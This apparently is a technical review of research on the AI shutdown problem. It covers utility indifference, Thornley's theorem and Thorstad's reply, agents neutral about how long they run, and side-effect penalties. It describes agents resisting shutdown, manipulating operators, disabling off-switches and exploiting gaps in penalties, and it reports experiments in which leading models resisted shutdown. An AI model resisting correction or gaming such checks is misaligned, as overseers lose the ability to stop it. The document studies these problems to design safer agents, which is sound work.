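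The original theorem is still correct. It covers any two actions from any finite set, and the agent still prefers leaving the button alone to disabling it. But the theorem only rules out giving up something the agent values in order to influence the button, and the third option harms people without affecting the button. The same failure can occur with only two options, since an agent that had to choose between leaving the button alone and moving the data would move the data. The first pair of options looked safe because neither would do any damage if the button were pressed.

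The theorem also gives no protection when the agent would gain from interfering with the button. If disabling it freed some computing power and raised the value of the work to 11, the agent would prefer to disable it. If disabling it did not change the value of the work, the agent would have no preference.

The agent neglects its safeguards for the same reason. If the button has a loose wire, and fixing it would lower the value of the agent's work from 10 to 9.99, the agent leaves the wire loose. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It will not spend even a moment of computing time to ensure that the machinery stops when someone presses the button.

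This is hard to fix, because an agent that behaves exactly as if it had only its normal goal until the button is pressed will not use any resources to prepare for that. Telling it to protect the button above all else would also be a mistake, since it could then use enormous resources to check repeatedly that it can still shut down. Soares and colleagues leave open how much of its resources an agent should devote to preparing for shutdown.

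### Managing the news

Another failure can occur when the agent observes more than the state of the button. Suppose it also sees a coin toss, and its normal utility is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. It can either watch or build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent watches, heads and tails remain equally likely given no press, so watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, acting as if committing to press the button after tails could prevent the coin from landing tails.

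Soares and colleagues call this behaviour "managing the news", a phrase they borrow from the philosopher David Lewis. An agent that cannot reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive whenever it gets bad news, so that the programmers shut it down in those cases. If the programmers tend to press the button after what the agent considers good news, the agent has a reason to change the programmers.

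The extra outcomes are essential because if the agent could observe only "pressed" or "not pressed", there would be no separate chance event to link to the button.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the same problem in a simpler design, where the agent always gives 75 percent weight to the button not being pressed and 25 percent to it being pressed. If an asteroid is 99 percent likely to hit the Earth, this agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if the asteroid hits. The agent then calculates that the chance of a strike has fallen to 25 percent.

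A possible remedy is to have the agent consider what would happen if someone held the button in place, instead of what it can infer from the button not being pressed. Holding the button in place has no effect on a coin, so the arm would be worth only 5. Soares and colleagues thought some reasoning of this kind might work. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed a version of it, but Arbital reports a suspicion that their agent could misjudge the real world, because it ignores true connections between the button and other events.

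### Switching between two goals

Another remedy is to base the compensation on what the agent could expect at the moment of the press, rather than only on its first action, as in the coin example. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent can expect 0, so building the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, no more than watching. Armstrong's formula already compares worlds with the same history up to the event. Soares and colleagues note that an agent with many actions and observations needs a separate correction for every partial history.

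*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) proves that, when an agent switches rewards at a given time, a correction at that moment can make it act optimally for the first reward before the switch and for the second afterwards. The paper's example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. If the robot adds up the rewards from both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. With the correction, it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and later serves whoever has one.

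Some researchers therefore consider the narrow problem solved, because an agent can switch between two goals without any incentive to control the switch. This seems right, but Arbital's definition of the problem also requires the agent to want to keep the switch working, even if it can rewrite its own code. The corrected agent doesn't want this. *'Indifference' methods* acknowledges that the agent would lose no expected reward by deleting its correction. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also requires the agent to build the same button into any new machine it makes. By that standard the problem was still open after several workshops, and the companion reports that "nobody came up with a really good idea".

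A later paper, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), starts from the fact that designers cannot list every way an AI could resist shutdown. In one example, an AI gets nothing if it obeys a request to stop, so ignoring the request is never worse for it than obeying. If the designers make ignoring the request impossible, the AI's best choice becomes an action called "unplug". The paper proposes turning nearly any goal into a corrigible version, using predictions of the reward the AI would get if it could prevent changes to its goal without penalty.

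### Indifference and sensible betting

There is also a general conflict between indifference to shutdown and good decisions under uncertainty. Take two conditions on an agent with a given utility function:

- **Sensible betting:** if two options lead to the same chance of a press, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- **Indifference:** if one option is better than another when the programmers press the button, and also better when they don't, the agent prefers it, whatever the two options do to the chance of a press.

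No agent can meet both conditions in every situation without having circular preferences. To see why, suppose the agent can bet on whether the programmers will press the button. It can place the bet quietly, which makes the chance of a press 10 percent, or loudly, which makes it 90 percent. A winning bet pays 1, and betting on the more likely result carries a fee of 0.1.

| | Utility if they press | Utility if they don't | Expected utility |
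|---|---|---|---|
| **Quiet bet on a press** | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Quiet bet on no press** | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| **Loud bet on a press** | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| **Loud bet on no press** | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The two conditions together require the following preferences:

1. Quiet bet on no press over quiet bet on a press (sensible betting, 0.8 against 0.1).
2. Quiet bet on a press over loud bet on a press (indifference, since 1 beats 0.9 and 0 beats −0.1).
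3. Loud bet on a press over loud bet on no press (sensible betting).
4. Loud bet on no press over quiet bet on no press (indifference).

The last preference completes a cycle, as can happen in majority voting. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser avoids the cycle by giving up indifference. The agent with the 2015 correction avoids it too, but bets badly because it considers only the column for no press. It chooses the loud bet on no press even though it expects to lose that bet nine times in ten.

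The conflict needs at least four options. In a cycle of three preferences, at least two come from the same condition, and they combine into a single preference of the same kind. The third preference would have to contradict that combined preference, which is impossible because an option that is better in both cases also has the higher expected utility when the chance of a press is the same. Testing both conditions on menus of two or three options would therefore never reveal a contradiction.

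Designers may not want to satisfy either condition fully. Suppose one plan earns people's trust honestly and another manipulates them, and both make the button equally unlikely to be pressed. Under sensible betting, the agent prefers the plan with the higher expected utility, even if it is the manipulative one. So the result does not rule out a safe shutdown button, but any successful design will have to break at least one of the two conditions, preferably in a limited and predictable way.

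### More than one correction

People may also want to redirect an agent instead of shutting it down. Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, studied this case in *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*. An agent starts at B and can move among three places, A, B and C. After ten steps, it receives a reward that depends on where it ends up. At the start, humans will correct it so that it goes to A, unless it disables the correction and moves freely.

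The agent is weakly corrigible if at least one of its optimal policies allows the correction, and strictly corrigible if all of them do. If the reward depends only on the final place, the agent is weakly corrigible towards A when no other place has a higher reward. It can't be strictly corrigible, because it could disable the correction and still walk to A for the same reward.

Humans might want to send the agent to B or C instead. To be weakly corrigible towards all three places, it must value them equally, which means it has no goal of its own. This problem arises whenever there is more than one possible correction. Even an agent that only has to accept being sent to either A or B must value those two equally.

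The designers could instead give a higher reward for every place the agent reaches after a correction. The agent would then be strictly corrigible towards all three in this environment. But it would also manipulate humans into correcting it if it could and they were not already planning to.

One commenter suggested compensating the agent for the correction, as in utility indifference. TurnTrout replied that manipulating the humans would still be one of the agent's optimal policies. Another commenter objected that the proof covers only rewards for the final state, and that a reward for the whole path could penalise the agent for disabling correction. TurnTrout had described such a penalty as a "hacky prohibition". In 2023 he criticised his own post on more basic grounds, writing that the mathematics was correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because reward in machine learning is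 a signal for updating a system and not the system's goal.

### Prevent, leave or cause

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved a theorem that does not assume a utility function. The agent has three options. It can try to prevent a press, leave the button alone, or try to cause a press. The chance of a press is lowest if it tries to prevent one and highest if it tries to cause one, and the choice affects nothing else. The theorem has six assumptions:

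1. **Menu independence:** adding or removing other options does not change how the agent ranks two prospects.
2. **Backward induction:** the agent predicts what it will do or get at the next step, and judges its present options accordingly.
3. **Indifference to attempted manipulation:** other things equal, the agent does not care whether it has tried to influence the button.
4. **Indifference to shifted probability:** moving probability between prospects that the agent values equally makes no difference to it.
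5. **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
6. **Better chances:** the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.

Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers to keep running will always try to prevent a press, and one that prefers to shut down will always try to cause one. Assumptions 3 and 4 imply that the agent values shutdown equally whichever option came before it, and likewise for continued running. By transitivity, its preference between running and shutdown is therefore the same after every option. The three options then differ only in their probabilities of running and shutdown, and by assumption 6 the agent picks the one most likely to lead to the outcome it prefers.

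Like Arrow's theorem, this result still holds when more options are added. By menu independence, an agent that prefers preventing a press to leaving the button alone will keep that preference when it has a hundred other options. It may choose one of those, but it will never choose to leave the button alone while it can try to prevent a press.

To keep the agent from interfering with the button, a designer has to build an agent that either breaks one of the assumptions or has no preference between running and shutdown. Thornley points out that agents with a correction term like Armstrong's break menu independence, because their compensation for shutdown depends on what else they could have done. He is also exploring agents with incomplete preferences.

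Training the agent to dislike interfering with the button could also break assumption 3, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result. An agent that learns not to block a person's way to the button may have learned to avoid only that method, and could still make threats or build a decoy button. Even a general dislike of interfering might be too weak to stop the agent when it has an unusually good opportunity.

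### What a request changes

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts Thornley's theorem but disputes its importance for catastrophic risk. Thorstad argues that the theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down, and the request may change those preferences. For example, a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk would rather eat it than not, but may prefer to drop it if its owner tells it to.

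A shutdown request changes the agent's beliefs, because it is evidence that carrying on could have terrible results. An agent that wants to avoid those results may prefer to shut down, even if all six assumptions hold. A request can also change what the agent cares about, because resisting shutdown after a request means defying someone's wishes. An agent that values those wishes will not be indifferent between trying to prevent a button press and leaving the button alone, so assumption 3 fails without special training about buttons.

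According to Thorstad, anyone using the theorem to argue for catastrophic risk would have to show that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, even after an emphatic warning. The difficulty of making an agent do everything people want does not show this.

This is a good reply to anyone who takes the theorem alone as proof that agents will resist shutdown, but it is less useful as a safety guarantee. The argument about beliefs relies on the agent treating a shutdown request as good evidence, and in the off-switch game a sufficiently confident agent stops deferring to a human who sometimes makes mistakes. The reply also assumes that the agent has already received a request. An agent that would rather keep running could act earlier to prevent the request.

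Experiments suggest that telling a model to allow its shutdown reduces resistance but does not always eliminate it. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen AI models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. None of these tasks involved serious harm, so they are weak evidence about how a model would respond when the stakes are much higher.

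## Incomplete preferences and agents neutral about how long they run

One way around Thornley's theorem is to build an agent with no preference between running and shutting down. An ordinary utility maximiser that was indifferent between the two would start to prefer either one if it were made even slightly better. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes a lack of preference that remains after such improvements.

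A trajectory is everything that happens in an agent's run, step by step, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The proposal is to train agents that have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. If such an agent cared only about paperclips, it would prefer making nine in two steps to making five in two steps, but it would have no preference between making five in two steps and making a million in three.

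### Testing for a missing preference

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when those are its only two options. If it sometimes chooses X and sometimes Y, it lacks a preference.

An agent that chooses at random between two options may value them exactly equally, or it may be unable to rank them. Improving one option slightly can show which is true. Take a customer who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream. If the customer valued the two equally, adding chocolate chips they like to the mint would make them choose it every time. But this customer always chooses mint with chips over plain mint and still chooses at random between mint with chips and pistachio. No set of utilities fits all three results, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint, and those have different utilities. The customer's preferences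 are therefore incomplete, and showing this requires comparing three flavours.

Such a gap usually has limits. If the seller put raisins in the mint, the customer might always choose pistachio. The gaps in Thornley's agent have no limits, so no improvement to a trajectory, however large, makes the agent prefer it to a trajectory of a different length.

### From trajectories to lotteries

An agent that chooses at random between lengths sounds dangerous, since it might choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that a competent agent in the wider world is never certain how long it will run. Whatever it does, it gives every length some probability. Resisting and allowing shutdown are then two lotteries over the same lengths, and the agent can have a preference between them. In one example, the agent expects these results:

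| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| **Short run** | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 0 paperclips (10% likely) |
| **Long run** | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) |

Allowing shutdown yields 1.2 paperclips on average and resisting yields 1.8, so an agent that maximises expected paperclips resists. Thornley's agent allows shutdown, because that yields more paperclips for either length of run.

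The derivation starts by extending the lack of preference from trajectories to lotteries. This takes three conditions:

- The agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible trajectory of the one to some possible trajectory of the other.
- Its preferences never form a cycle.
- If it has any preferences between lotteries whose possible lengths only partly overlap, it has them in the clearest cases, where one lottery is very likely to give a better trajectory and certain not to give a worse one.

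An agent that meets these conditions has preferences only between lotteries with exactly the same set of possible trajectory lengths. Thornley's proof resembles a majority cycle. It uses six lotteries over three equally likely states of the world. Each lottery gives a better trajectory than the next in two of the states, and a trajectory of a different length in the third. The sixth is related to the first in the same way, so an agent that ranked lotteries on this basis would have cyclic preferences, which nobody could discover by looking at a single pair.

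The next condition is that an agent with no preference between several prizes will not give anything up to change their odds. For example, if an ice cream shop spins a wheel to pick a free flavour, a customer with no preference among the flavours on it will not pay a dollar to bias the wheel. Likewise, an agent with no preference between lengths will not give up paperclips to make some lengths more likely. It follows that if one lottery is at least as good as another at every possible length, and better at one, the agent always chooses it, whatever the probabilities of the lengths. Thornley calls this property Neutrality.

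The safety result depends mostly on the rule against costly shifts. The earlier conditions determine which lotteries the agent may rank, but not whether it ranks allowing shutdown above resisting. Suppose an agent prefers one option to another only when two yardsticks agree. Both count paperclips, but the first adds 10 for a long run and the second adds 10 for a short run. This agent also has no preference between any short run and any long run in the table. Resisting scores 10.8 on the first yardstick and allowing scores 2.2, while on the second, resisting scores 2.8 and allowing scores 10.2. The agent therefore has no preference between them and chooses at random whether to resist.

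Thornley expects ordinary training to teach the rule, because trainers would not want a coffee-fetching robot to spend its user's money bribing a barista to hand over one of two identical cups rather than the other. This argument is good when the two results are equally good for the user, but weaker when they differ as much as five paperclips and a million.

### From pairs to menus

For longer menus, Thornley adds a rule called Maximality. The agent never chooses an option if it prefers something else on the menu, and it chooses at random among all the options that remain. Suppose that for every way of resisting on the menu, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good at every length and better at one. The agent then never resists, however many options it has, because a single preferred alternative eliminates an option and adding more options cannot bring it back.

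New options can still cause problems if they include a way of resisting with no such counterpart. Thornley thinks this is rare, because the agent could nearly always use the same resources for something it values. One exception is an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Another occurs when surviving after resisting would be evidence that the agent is powerful. Suppose the agent in the table would expect 10 paperclips instead of 2 if it resisted and survived. Resisting is now worse in a short run (0 against 1) but better in a long one (10 against 3), so Neutrality does not determine which option it chooses.

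In this case, adding a third option, half-hearted resistance, helps. Surviving after half-hearted resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent might then expect 11 paperclips. Neutrality rules out serious resistance in favour of half-hearted resistance, which raises the chance of a long run only from 10 to 10.01 percent.

Thornley also derives a stronger property, Neutrality+, for cases in which neither option is better at every length. It requires a common scale for utilities at different lengths and some standard conditions, such as transitivity. The agent then chooses the option X with the highest total

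Σ u_l(X_l),

where u_l(X_l) is the expected utility of X if the run has length l. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length. By leaving the probabilities out, the agent behaves like a person who is certain that nothing can change when they will die. Such a person would still invest. If one option adds $1 to a user's account in the first step and another adds $3 in the second, the totals are 2 and 3, because the $1 counts in both the short run and the long run.

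The agent can still manage the news, as the agent with the correction term did. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a long run will bring an extra $3, and the agent can build a robot in advance that resists shutdown only after good news. In Thornley's example, the robot raises expected earnings in a long run from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves expected earnings in a short run at $2. The agent builds the robot if the robot costs nothing, but if both lengths have equal weight, a cost of about 42 cents is enough to deter it.

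### An option that loses to nothing and is never best

Because Maximality compares options two at a time, it can let through an option that a test of the whole menu would reject. Suppose two yardsticks score three options:

| | Yardstick 1 | Yardstick 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 |
| **C** | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A does worse than C on yardstick 2, and B does worse than C on yardstick 1, so neither beats C on both and C passes the pairwise test. With weight w on the first yardstick and 1 − w on the second, A's combined score is w, B's is 1 − w, and C's is always 0.4. C beats A only if w is below 0.4 and beats B only if w is above 0.6, so it can beat either one but is never the best of the three.

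With two options, the tests give the same result. If one option does not beat the other on both yardsticks, the other does at least as well on one of them, so it is best or joint best when that yardstick gets all the weight. Testing an agent only on pairs would therefore never reveal which rule it follows.

*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) gives the same example in terms of bets. One bet pays 1 if an event happens, another pays 1 if it doesn't, and a third pays 0.4 either way. The chooser knows only that the event's probability is between 25 and 75 percent. Maximality allows all three bets. Isaac Levi's rule allows an option only if it is best for at least one of the possible probabilities, which excludes the sure 0.4. A cautious rule that compares worst-case expectations allows only the sure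 0.4, since either of the other bets could have an expected value as low as 0.25.

Random mixtures often remove the conflict between Maximality and Levi's rule. Tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B is worth 0.5 on both yardsticks, which beats C. Peter Walley proved that the two rules agree if the chooser can mix options freely and the set of possible probabilities includes its boundary. Schervish and colleagues found a case where part of the boundary is missing and the rules still disagree. One option would tie for best at a single probability, which lies outside the set. The option is therefore never best for any probability in the set, yet no mixture of the others beats it for all of them.

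A neutral agent's two yardsticks could be its success in a short run and in a long run. Suppose A and B allow shutdown and C resists it. Neither A nor B is as good as C at both lengths, so the shutdown theorem does not apply, and an agent with only Neutrality and Maximality may choose C. Neutrality+ removes this problem by fixing the weights. With equal weights, A and B each total 1 and C totals 0.8, so the agent allows shutdown. But fixed weights make the agent resist whenever resisting has the highest total. In the example about evidence of power, with only the original two options, serious resistance totals 10 and allowing shutdown totals 4, so the agent resists.

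### Does repeated choice fill the gaps?

Repeated choices create a different problem. Suppose an agent has A and cannot rank B against either A or A−, a slightly worse version of A. It might swap A for B and then B for A−. Each swap is acceptable by itself, but together they leave the agent with something worse than it started with. John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that incomplete preferences lead agents into plans that are worse by their own standards. An agent that noticed this might protect itself by filling the gaps in its preferences, and so lose its neutrality about how long it runs.

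Petersen (2023) proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that the agent can avoid such losses and keep the gaps in its preferences. It has to compare whole plans instead of single swaps, and reject any plan if it prefers the result of another available plan. In the example, it may end up with A or B, but not with A−.

Repeated choice could still shrink the set of acceptable options until the agent acted as if its preferences were complete. Petersen proves that this does not happen when unexpected choices bring no new options. New options can have some effect. Suppose the agent gives up A for B and is then unexpectedly offered A− in exchange for B. It refuses because it has already passed up A, which is better than A−. From then on it acts as if it preferred B to A−, although it cannot rank them.

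The effect has a limit. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options within a group but no two from different groups. If its preferences are transitive and no chance events intervene, the agent can still choose arbitrarily among the best options from each group, at least one per group, no matter how many choices it has already made.

For trajectories, each length forms one group. The limit protects much less once every option has some chance of producing every length. An agent with Neutrality+ can rank all these options, so they form a single group, and the theorem guarantees only one open option. Safety then depends on the agent keeping the ranking that Neutrality+ gives it. Thornley concedes that this ranking breaks a standard axiom of expected utility theory, which might give the agent a reason to change its preferences, but expects that such a change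 would be difficult and have significant drawbacks.

Wentworth disputed the importance of Petersen's result in comments on the post, writing that it "just frontloads all the trammelling", their term for the loss of acceptable options. On this view, the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If the plan leaves the shutdown button unpressed, the agent may stop its operators from pressing it. Another commenter pointed out that an agent holding A might be able to swap it for B and then swap B for A+, an improved version of A. The planning rule lets the agent finish with B or A+ but not keep A. If A and B differ in whether someone has pressed the button, the agent cannot leave the button alone.

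Petersen replied that the number of plans acceptable at the start matters, because an agent that doesn't mind which of them it gets has no reason to shift probability between them. Thornley's other conditions are supposed to stop the agent from interfering with the shutdown button. At the time, Petersen had not yet combined the planning rule with those conditions in one formal model. The theorem shows that gaps can survive repeated choice, but Wentworth is right that this alone does not make an agent safe to shut down.

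### Training agents to choose at random

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) tested whether training can produce agents with no preference between run lengths. Their agents moved around small grids that contained coins and a button for delaying shutdown. In the main example, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. The best available coin is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. The researchers also used eight other grids.

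They trained the agents on series of runs in the same grid. The reward for a coin was its value, as a share of the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, multiplied by

0.9^(N − (i − 1)/k).

Here N is the number of times the agent has already chosen that length in the series, i − 1 is the number of runs so far, and k is the number of possible lengths. After eight long runs and two short ones, the multiplier is about 0.73 for another long run and 1.37 for another short one. The agent could not tell which run it was in, so it could not alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy with the highest expected reward chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible whichever length it chooses.

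Each agent trained on 131,072 runs, in 2,048 series of 64. The researchers measured usefulness as the average share of coins collected out of those available at the chosen length. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, this is 1 for an even split, about 0.47 for a 90–10 split, and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. The agents learned to be both useful and neutral, and did not need many more runs than agents with a conventional reward to collect coins effectively. Thorstad describes a 2026 study in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained deep reinforcement-learning agents with the same kind of reward and got near-optimal scores on both measures in grids.

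This is encouraging evidence that training can produce the preferences the proposal starts from. But an agent in the 2025 grids fully controls whether its run is short or long. The experiments therefore do not test the rule against accepting a loss to shift probability between short and long runs, which matters when the agent can only change the probabilities.

### The cost in performance

Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much performance. He compares them to a person who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes. This ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does as well as it can at each run length, but ignores the benefits of making its run longer. In one of his examples, there are two coins to collect, and a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. A conventional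 agent presses the button and collects both coins, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time.

The loss grows with the number of coins available only in a long run. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 101, the neutral agent averages 51 coins instead of 101, but still gets a perfect score for usefulness. More lengths can make the loss worse. With ten possible lengths and nearly all the coins available only in the longest run, an agent that chooses evenly among the lengths collects, on average, about a tenth as many coins as a conventional agent.

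Thornley answers the charge of bad reasoning by distinguishing the neutral agent from the tax-dodger. The tax-dodger prefers being free and slightly poorer to being in jail and slightly richer, and his mistake is to ignore that preference. A neutral agent has no comparable preference for a long run over a short one. This defends the agent's consistency, but its user may still prefer the long run.

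Outside the grids, the agent would not choose its length at random, but ignoring the probability of each length can also lose its user money. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 for its user by working or $2 by stealing. It will earn a further $100 if it is still running at the next step, which is 99 percent likely if it works and 1 percent likely if it steals. Working is therefore worth $100 on average and stealing $3. The neutral agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more whether the agent runs for the shorter or the longer time.

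Thornley replies that the agent will let people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to care about not stealing. This is an advantage over an agent that steals and resists shutdown, but it helps only if people notice the behaviour and can repair the damage. A reckless agent may do irreversible harm before anyone shuts it down.

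## Impact measures

An impact measure is a penalty for side effects, meant to limit the damage an agent does before anyone corrects it. For example, designers who reward a robot for crossing a room quickly may forget to penalize it for breaking a vase in its path. If the robot breaks the vase, correcting the reward afterwards will not repair it.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) divides the problem into three parts. The agent needs a default world to compare the results of its actions with, a measure of the difference, and a model that predicts what each action will change. The default world is usually what would result from a baseline action, such as doing nothing.

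### The attainable-utility penalty

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a measure called attainable utility preservation. The designers give the agent some auxiliary goals in addition to its main one. The agent does not pursue these goals, but it checks how much each action would change its ability to achieve them. For an action a in situation s, the penalty is

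Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, baseline)|.

The sum runs over the auxiliary goals, and Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to achieve at goal i if it took action a first. To make the penalty comparable across situations, the agent can divide it by the sum of the Q_i(s, baseline). It then subtracts the result, multiplied by a weight λ, from the main reward.

Suppose the robot can either wait or push past the vase and break it. Its auxiliary goals are to keep the vase dusted and the floor clean.

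| | Wait (baseline) | Push past |
|---|---|---|
| **Main reward** | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Most it could achieve at dusting the vase** | 10 | 0 |
| **Most it could achieve at cleaning the floor** | 10 | 8 |

The penalty for pushing past is 10 + 2 = 12. Dividing by the baseline total of 20 gives 0.6. With λ = 1, pushing past is worth 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 and waiting is worth 0, so the robot waits.

Neither auxiliary goal has to be what the designers care about. They may want the vase to hold flowers, a goal nobody listed, but a broken vase can't do that either. Turner and colleagues argue that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, so preserving its ability to achieve arbitrary goals often preserves its ability to achieve the right one.

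The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that avoids shutdown by hiding from its operators is better able to achieve every auxiliary goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

An earlier measure, relative reachability, counts only losses. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues introduced it in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). It averages, over every state the world could be in, how much harder an action makes it for the agent to reach that state:

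(1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0).

Here |S| is the number of states, c is the state after the action and b is the baseline state. R(x; s) is near 1 if the agent can get from x to s quickly and 0 if it can never get there. Naiff and Goel show that both measures are cases of one formula, differing in which goals they include and whether they count gains. Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, so a world with 1,000 states needs a million values.

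### What to compare with

The choice of baseline can give an agent strange incentives. If the baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, the agent has a reason to stop clocks and interrupt other people's work, because running clocks and people working both change the world from that state.

Another baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Without the robot, the vase would have broken. The robot rescues the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to return the world to the baseline.

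Attainable utility preservation uses a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing from the current situation onwards. This removes the agent's reason to undo the rescue, but also its reason to undo things it should undo, such as opening a door to fetch the groceries. Doing nothing can also be harmful. If a self-driving car is entering a bend, doing nothing causes a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for an action that causes the same crash.

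### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tested the penalty in five small grids. At each step the agent could move in one of four directions or do nothing, and an episode lasted at most 20 steps. In four grids it earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, and in the other it earned the reward for rescuing a vase. Each grid had one side effect to avoid:

- pushing a crate into a corner, where it would stay
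- bumping into a person who was pacing up and down
- disabling an off-switch
- putting the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt
- blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

The agent had 30 auxiliary goals, each assigning random rewards to the states of the grid. The researchers compared the full method with relative reachability, an agent that had no penalty, and versions that changed one design choice. A pass means the agent achieved the best possible outcome.

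| | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full method** | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| **Relative reachability** | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| **No penalty** | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| **Looks only one step ahead** | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| **Starting-state baseline** | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| **Never-acted baseline** | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
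| **Penalises losses only** | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The version that looked one step ahead failed because the agent could still act in later rounds. Suppose the only auxiliary goal pays 1 for every step the agent stays on, and each step counts for 0.996 times as much as the one before. If the agent disables the switch now, this goal is worth 250. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so the goal is worth 249. The penalty is the difference, which is only 1, even though an agent that kept doing nothing would be off for good. The full method avoids this by comparing the results after several steps of inaction.

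When the weight λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal square, because reaching it ended the episode and reduced its ability at every auxiliary goal to zero. The usual way to set λ, as Naiff and Goel describe it, is to start high and lower it until the agent does something useful. This works only if the agent becomes useful before it becomes harmful.

Just five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect in the crate grid. This supports the idea that an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to achieve others, at least in a small grid. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports similarly cautious behaviour in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which patterns evolve by simple rules.

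### A longer list of actions

In the vase example, any λ of at least 0.5 keeps the robot from pushing past, if it waits when the two options tie. The 0.5 is the gain from pushing past (0.3) divided by the penalty (0.6). The same calculation works for any finite menu. Overman and Bayati (2026) proved in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that if every option except the baseline has a penalty above zero, some finite weight makes the agent choose the baseline everywhere. A weight equal to the largest ratio of gain to penalty is enough.

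The condition on the penalty is essential. Suppose the robot can also save time by propping open the front door, which lets the cat escape. This gains 0.3 and affects neither dusting nor floor cleaning, so its penalty is zero, and increasing the penalty's weight will not prevent it. The same failure would occur if the robot could only prop the door open or wait, but a larger set of actions is more likely to include one like this.

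Continuous actions can break the proof even if every change has a penalty. Suppose turning a dial by a small amount t gains t and has a penalty of t², as can happen when the current setting is the best one for an auxiliary goal. If the penalty has weight λ, the net value is t − λt², which is positive whenever t is between 0 and 1/λ. Increasing λ makes the agent turn the dial less, but the agent still turns it some amount however large λ is.

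### Actions with many parts

An action can also consist of several adjustable parts, such as the settings in a file. The following count, which is original to this report, assumes that small changes affect the agent's abilities linearly, so doubling a change doubles its effect and the effects of different parts add up.

Suppose an action has d parts and the penalty covers N auxiliary goals. For small changes to the action, keeping the agent's ability at one goal the same means satisfying one linear equation in d unknowns. N goals give N equations, so the agent can make small changes in at least d − N independent directions without any penalty.

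Take a machine with three dials and two auxiliary goals. If the agent turns the dials by x, y and z, its ability changes by x + y at one goal and by y + z at the other. The penalty is

|x + y| + |y + z|.

If the agent can move only the x dial, the penalty is |x|, so any change is penalized. If it can move both x and y, the penalty is |x + y| + |y|, which is still zero only when neither dial moves. But with all three dials, the agent can turn x up by 1, y down by 1 and z up by 1 without penalty. If its main reward is x + y + z, this move earns it 1. If turning the z dial also releases fumes, the penalty doesn't count the harm to people nearby.

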